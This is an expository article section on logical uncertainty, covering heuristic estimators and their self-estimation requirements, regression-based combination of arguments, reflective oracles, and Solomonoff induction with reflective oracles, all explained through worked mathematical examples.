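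Finally, a logical inductor assigns prices to sentences but does not decide which ones deserve attention. In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer proposed a theory of bounded inductive rationality that applies a similar idea to decisions. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), a paper on systems that learn from rewards, describes their agent as giving each finite decision problem to the highest-bidding trader. The paper treats the criterion for this agent and the logical induction criterion as precise versions of the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that nobody can reliably beat the market because prices already reflect the available information.

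An auction of this kind addresses the choice between actions, which logical induction leaves out. It could also be used to decide how long to think, with "bet now" and "calculate for another hour" as the options. But running the auction takes computing time, so Savage's worry about the effort of deciding how long to think would apply here too.

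## How do heuristic estimators and reflective oracles treat estimates of themselves?

Logical inductors learn from track records, because traders whose bets make money gain influence over the prices. Mathematicians also estimate quantities more directly with heuristic arguments, in which they reason about how a problem is built. For example, let N be a billion. By the prime number theorem, about one in a billion whole numbers near e^N is prime, so the trillion numbers after e^N should contain about 1,000 primes. A count below 500 or above 2,000 would be very surprising, but proving that the count lies within that range may take a computation too long to run.

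In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu asked whether an algorithm could weigh such arguments in general. They defined a heuristic estimator as a hypothetical algorithm that takes a precisely specified quantity and a set of formal arguments, and outputs the estimate those arguments support. It is guided by a presumption of independence, so it treats two parts of a problem as unrelated until it is given an argument that they are connected.

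In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), Christiano, Hilton and colleagues ask how a heuristic estimator should estimate its own estimates. They mainly want to understand neural networks. If a network misbehaves once in a billion runs, testers need about a billion runs to see it happen, but they might be able to estimate the rate by reasoning about the network's structure, without observing a failure.

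### A sum of twenty digits

The running example is Y, the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no information about a digit, an estimator should estimate it as 4.5, the average of 0 to 9. The table shows how the estimate of Y should change with the arguments the estimator receives.

| Arguments received | Estimate of Y |
|---|---|
| None about particular digits | 20 × 4.5 = 90 |
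| √101 is between 10.049875 and 10.049879, so its digit is 5, 6, 7 or 8 | 6.5 + 19 × 4.5 = 92 |
| The digit for √101 is 5 | 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5 |
| The digits for √101 and √102 are 5 and 4 | 5 + 4 + 18 × 4.5 = 90 |
| All twenty digits | 78 |

A coherent distribution over PA would have an expectation of 78 from the start. A heuristic estimator reaches 78 only when somebody supplies the calculations. It does not search for arguments itself, just as a proof checker does not search for proofs.

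The 2022 paper already proposed some basic requirements. The estimate of a sum should equal the sum of the estimates, and an estimator given a proof that Y ≥ 0 should not estimate Y as negative. It should also estimate the constant 4 as 4, but it need not estimate 2 × 2 as 4 until it is given an argument that includes the multiplication.

### Errors that nobody could have predicted

A reasoner who expects the next argument to raise an estimate should raise the estimate now. Christiano and colleagues turn this into a requirement called iterated estimation. Write est(Y | A) for the estimate of Y based on a set of arguments A. If B contains every argument in A, and perhaps more, then

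est(est(Y | B) | A) = est(Y | A).

For example, let A contain only the proof for √101, and let B contain the proofs for both √101 and √102. The inner estimate, est(Y | B), is 90, which anyone could work out using both proofs. An estimator that has received only the first proof should estimate the inner estimate as 90.5, because it has no reason to expect the second digit to be lower than 4.5. The second proof appears in the description of the quantity, so the estimator could in principle read it there. Christiano and colleagues want it to use only the arguments in A, because combining arguments is difficult in general.

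The equation covers both present and later estimates. It is the counterpart of expectation-reflection when A and B are the same, and is closer to van Fraassen's principle about future beliefs when B contains more arguments.

A reasoner's errors can average zero and still be predictable. One example is the person discussed earlier, whose credence in rain will be 0.2 or 0.6 depending on mood, while the chance of rain is 40% either way. The error, meaning the chance minus the credence, is 0.2 in one mood and −0.2 in the other, so it averages 0. But the error multiplied by the credence averages ½ × 0.2 × 0.2 − ½ × 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.04. Anyone who knows this person's credence can therefore predict the direction of the error.

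Error orthogonality is meant to exclude such cases. For any quantities X and Y, and any sets of arguments A and C that are both contained in B, it requires

est((Y − est(Y | B)) × est(X | C) | A) = 0.

If the left-hand side were not 0, the estimator would expect to improve its estimate of Y by adding some multiple of its estimate of X. It had all the arguments behind the estimate of X, so its estimate of Y should already include that improvement.

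The condition that B contains C matters. Let X be the sixth decimal of √101, let C contain the proof of its value, and let A and B contain no arguments. The error in the estimate of Y is now Y − 90, which tends to be positive when the digit is high. An estimator that treats the twenty digits as independent and random should estimate the product at 8.25, the variance of a random digit. The estimate of 90 was still reasonable, because the estimator did not have the proof when making it.

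Christiano and colleagues point out that deriving iterated estimation from error orthogonality by setting X to 1 requires a further assumption, that multiplying a quantity by the estimator's own estimate of 1 leaves its estimate of that quantity unchanged. Their other requirements do not guarantee this.

### Satisfying the requirement by fiat

Christiano and colleagues also object to their own proposal that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat". Whenever it is asked to estimate est(Y | B), it could check that B contains the arguments A it was given, calculate est(Y | A), and output the result. The equation would then always hold, but we would learn nothing from it about how the estimator treats other quantities. They want the equation to follow from the estimator's general behaviour.

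They compare this with a program that checks proofs. For any statement x and any supposed proof of it, we can prove the sentence "if the checker accepts this proof, then x". If the checker accepts the proof, the proof establishes x, and if it rejects the proof, a record of its run shows the rejection, which makes the sentence trivially true. A good checker should still verify our proof of this sentence step by step, without a special rule for accepting all sentences of that form.

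It is unclear whether the shortcut would work for an estimator that also has to respect proofs. Christiano and colleagues also have a more practical complaint, which is that even the simplest equation that follows from iterated estimation contains the estimator's own code, so it gives little help to someone still trying to write that code.

A coherent distribution can't use this shortcut, because coherence ties its expectation of its own expectation of X to its opinions about many other sentences. If the theory proves that Z = Ex(X), then Z must have the same expectation as Ex(X). The probabilities that Ex(X) exceeds various fractions must also average to that expectation, even when X is the truth value of a sentence about its own probability. This is why Benson-Tilsen needed a fixed-point theorem to show that a reflective distribution exists. A heuristic estimator can give different values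 to 2 × 2 and 4, so a special rule for one form of expression need not affect its other estimates.

Part of the objection carries over, because expectation-reflection places no direct limit on the probability of an ordinary conjecture. Satisfying it is therefore little evidence that a theory is good, as the market with every price at $0 showed. The problem is worst for reasoners whose opinions are not yet coherent, who are the ones a theory of logical probability is supposed to describe. Logical inductors largely avoid the problem, because their self-knowledge follows from the betting criterion.

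### Accuracy over a distribution of problems

Christiano and colleagues try to avoid self-reference by replacing the outer estimate with a real average over a fixed probability distribution of problems of one type. Let Y be the true answer to a randomly chosen problem, f the estimate, and X any other number calculated from the problem. The estimate is X-accurate if the average of (Y − f) × X is 0, or equivalently, if adding a multiple of X to f cannot reduce the average squared error.

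If X is 1, accuracy means that the errors average to 0, as in iterated estimation. If X is f itself, the estimate is called self-accurate, and no straight-line rule can predict its errors from its size. This corresponds to error orthogonality.

For example, suppose each problem is to evaluate 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3b ignores the first term, so its error is 2a. The estimate is 1-accurate because 2a averages to 0, and self-accurate because 2a is also independent of 3b. It is not a-accurate, because the average of 2a × a is 2.

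Accuracy gives a clear standard for combining arguments. If two arguments support different estimates, the combined estimate should be accurate with respect to both. Linear regression achieves this by finding the weighted sum of the two estimates with the smallest average squared error. Christiano and colleagues examine whether this is practical in two cases.

The first case is the average value of a product of n random quantities that follow a joint bell curve with mean 0. Leon Isserlis showed in 1918 that it can be calculated by dividing the quantities into pairs in every possible way, multiplying together the covariances of the pairs in each division, and adding up the results. The covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. The sum has three terms for four quantities and 654,729,075 terms for twenty.

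An estimator can save time by adding up only some of the terms. If each covariance is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, any partial sum is 1-accurate and self-accurate, because the missing terms have mean 0 and are uncorrelated with the included ones.

Combining two partial sums is harder. With four quantities there are three terms, s, t and u. Suppose one argument gives s + t and another gives t + u. Adding these estimates would count t twice. Regression instead multiplies each by 2/3 before adding them, and this weight depends on how many terms the two sums share. Some partial sums with enormous numbers of terms are easy to calculate because they factorise, but counting the terms that two of them share can be very hard.

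Christiano and colleagues prove that this counting problem is #P-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. For any puzzle of a standard logical type, they construct two partial sums that share exactly one term for each solution. A method that always found the regression weights quickly would therefore give a quick way to count the solutions.

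This result covers only exactly accurate estimates that are weighted sums of the original two. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that no other efficient method of combining them is exactly accurate either. They also give an algorithm that achieves approximate accuracy by sampling terms from one sum and checking how many belong to the other. The algorithm can be extremely slow when the sums are nearly identical, and Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a fast method exists in general.

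The second case is the permanent of a square matrix. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of these products. For example, the permanent of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. Calculating large permanents is also #P-hard, but there are three simple estimates.

| Estimate based on | What it ignores | Value for this matrix |
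|---|---|---|
| Row sums | The entries must be in different columns | ½ × 3 × 7 = 10.5 |
| Column sums | The entries must be in different rows | ½ × 4 × 6 = 12 |
| Sum of the whole matrix | Both restrictions | 2 × (10/4)² = 12.5 |

A natural way to combine them is to start with 12.5 and correct it once for each restriction, which gives 12.5 × (10.5/12.5) × (12/12.5) = 10.08, very close to the true value. But this method is not accurate in the technical sense, because it multiplies by its corrections, whereas accuracy concerns what can be gained by adding one. It is also undefined when the matrix sums to 0 and the other two estimates are not 0.

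Regression combines the estimates accurately for matrices with random, normally distributed entries, but it sometimes gives impossible answers. For a three-by-three matrix with a single 1 and 0s elsewhere, the row and column estimates are both 0, and the whole-matrix estimate is positive. Regression gives the whole-matrix estimate a negative weight, so the combined estimate is negative, although a matrix with no negative entries cannot have a negative permanent.

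A fixed positive answer for every matrix without negative entries might repair this, if the other weights were adjusted to keep the averages right. But it would discard all three estimates where they are most useful, and it would again satisfy a requirement by fiat.

Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy does not adequately replace the two requirements about self-estimates. They think its greatest limitation is that the choice of distribution is arbitrary. For instance, the sum of twenty particular digits is a single problem, and nothing about it determines which other problems to average over. They still believe a good estimator should be unable to predict its own errors, but they have no formal version of this idea that satisfies them.

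Even with a good rule for combining arguments, someone could mislead the estimator by choosing which arguments it receives. Suppose Y is a long sum, and an argument calculates all its positive terms and none of its negative ones. Demski's troll used true proofs in much the same way. Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether the estimator should have to notice the selection or may take the argument at face value. They suggest penalising each argument for the calculations it contains. This would favour short explanations in a search for good arguments, but it would not stop someone from supplying a misleading one.

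### Asking an oracle about oneself

Research on reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices, instead considers how reasoners with unlimited computing power handle self-estimates. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) wanted programs to be able to predict other programs that were trying to predict them.

In the game Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. If both players are programs that have access to each other's code, each could try to predict the other's choice by running the other's code, but then neither would ever finish.

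Their solution is an oracle that answers questions about programs that can toss coins and consult the same oracle. A query consists of a program M, which outputs 0 or 1, and a fraction p. The oracle's answer depends on the probability that M outputs 1:

- if it is greater than p, the oracle answers 1;
- if it is less than p, the oracle answers 0;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of answering 1.

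A program can use a reflective oracle to find its own probability of outputting 1 by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. The program first checks whether the probability is above 1/2, then whether it is above 1/4 or 3/4, depending on the first answer, and so on. If the probability exactly equals one of these fractions, the oracle's answer is random, but the search still works because the fraction is an endpoint of both halves.

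A program can ask the oracle about itself with p = 0.6 and output the opposite of the answer. If the program output 1 with probability above 0.6, the oracle would always answer 1, so the program would always output 0. If the probability were below 0.6, the oracle would always answer 0, so the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the oracle must answer 1 with probability 0.4, which makes the program output 1 with probability 0.6.

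Probabilistic reflection also assigns 60% to the corresponding sentence, but the distribution is then wrong about its own probabilities by an infinitesimal amount. The oracle avoids this error because the program's output is actually random. The drawback is that no program can reliably determine whether the output's probability is exactly 0.6.

### Why a reflective oracle exists

The general existence proof uses a fixed-point argument, like the proofs based on Kakutani's theorem. Fallenstein and colleagues give a simpler proof, using game theory, for a finite set of programs that consult the oracle only about each other and only a limited number of times.

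Suppose each query has a player who chooses the oracle's answer to it. Answering 0 gives a payoff of p, and answering 1 gives a payoff equal to the probability that M outputs 1, given how all the players choose their answers. A player who maximizes their payoff answers 1 if that probability is above p, answers 0 if it is below p, and is indifferent if they are equal. These are exactly the conditions for a reflective oracle. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium of this game provides the oracle's answers.

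A program may make the same query to the oracle several times and receive independent answers. The full proof therefore adds copies of each player and opponents who play a version of Matching Pennies against the copies. The payoffs force each copy to answer 1 with the same probability as the original.

Agents that use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions always play a Nash equilibrium, and for each equilibrium of the game, some reflective oracle leads them to play it. Since a game can have several equilibria, more than one oracle can satisfy the definition. For example, a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability greater than p = 1/2, and then outputs the answer, could output 1 always, never or half the time, depending on the oracle.

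### Predictors that belong to their own class

At first it was unclear whether any formula of arithmetic could define a reflective oracle. In 2016, Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable for programs with two possible outputs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* extends this to any finite number of outputs.

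The paper uses these oracles to solve an old problem in game theory. A player learns to predict opponents if the player's initial beliefs give positive probability to the opponents' actual strategies. The opponents may be learning in the same way, so the strategies a player considers should include best responses to such beliefs. Researchers had found only small sets of strategies with this property. With a reflective oracle, a set can contain both every computable strategy and best responses to beliefs about that set.

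In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) apply the method to agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. They report that such agents can consider every computable universe and still form consistent predictions of one another. Each agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it can justify cooperating because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

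A result about sequences of 0s and 1s shows most clearly why it helps for a predictor to belong to the class of hypotheses it considers. Suppose every even-numbered bit repeats the one before it, and the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. A good predictor should learn the rule for the even bits, but Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane found that Solomonoff's predictor can fail to do so. They used its own forecasts to choose the odd bits so that it never became reliably confident of the even ones.

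In a research fellowship project, *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves that a version with a reflective oracle always learns the rule. The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis H, which assigns probability 1 to each even bit repeating the bit before it and uses the predictor's own forecasts for the odd bits. Programs with the oracle can calculate those forecasts, so H is one of the predictor's hypotheses. The probability H assigns to the sequence so far can therefore exceed the predictor's by at most a constant factor.

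H and the predictor give every odd bit the same probability, so H can gain only on the even bits. Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of 90%, H gains a factor of 1/0.9. If this happened infinitely often, H's advantage would exceed any constant. The predictor's probability for the correct even bit must therefore approach 100%. The same method works for rules that only restrict the next bit's probability to a range, such as 30% to 50%.

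Kusum also proves a form of calibration that holds on every sequence. It concerns the predictor's average error over the occasions when its forecast falls in some range, with less weight given to forecasts near the ends of the range. This average approaches 0 if the total weight grows without limit. For logical inductors, the general theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues guarantees only that a similar average keeps returning close to 0, although they prove convergence when the market receives suitable feedback. The comparison is uneven because Kusum's predictor sees each bit before predicting the next, while a logical inductor may wait a very long time for a proof.

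### From programs to sentences

A reasoner with a reflective oracle can find out the result of any calculation that finishes, so it doesn't face the uncertainty that Savage's gambler did. For example, a program can calculate the 87,653rd digit of π and output 1 if it is a 7 and 0 otherwise. The program uses no randomness, so its probability of outputting 1 is either 0 or 1, and a single query with p = 1/2 reveals which. The oracle therefore doesn't give 10% to the sentence that the digit is a 7.

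Sentences that PA leaves open need separate treatment. The later papers use a stronger definition that also covers programs that may never finish. If a program has no output, the oracle can treat it as having any probability of outputting 1, as long as its answers for different values of p are consistent.

This is enough to build a coherent distribution over PA by Lindenbaum's method, using the oracle's answers to decide whether to accept each sentence or its negation. For each sentence φ, the method queries the oracle, with p = 1/2, about a program that searches for contradictions and outputs 0 if φ contradicts the sentences accepted so far and 1 if "not φ" does. It accepts φ if the oracle answers 1 and "not φ" if the oracle answers 0. The oracle's answer never leads to a contradiction, and when both choices are consistent, either answer works. The probability that the process accepts φ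 defines a coherent distribution, which programs with access to the oracle can compute to any precision.

Even if a program can calculate these probabilities, the distribution may assign the wrong probabilities to sentences about them. Expectation-reflection concerns such sentences, for example "Pr(φ) is above 1/2". If the oracle is limit-computable, these sentences can be written in arithmetic, but PA may be unable to settle them. The process can then accept either the sentence or its negation, and the definition of a reflective oracle does not require the one it accepts to be true. A program could calculate that φ has probability 0.9 while the distribution gives a high probability to "Pr(φ) is below 1/2".

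The results about games and sequences do not address this problem, because their hypotheses are about how programs behave and which symbol comes next in a sequence. If we gave Kusum's predictor a sequence of bits recording whether successive sentences are true, it would learn any computable pattern in them. But its guarantees do not ensure that its probabilities for "A", "B" and "A or B" are consistent with each other before it sees the answers, and they do not cover learning from a proof that A implies B.
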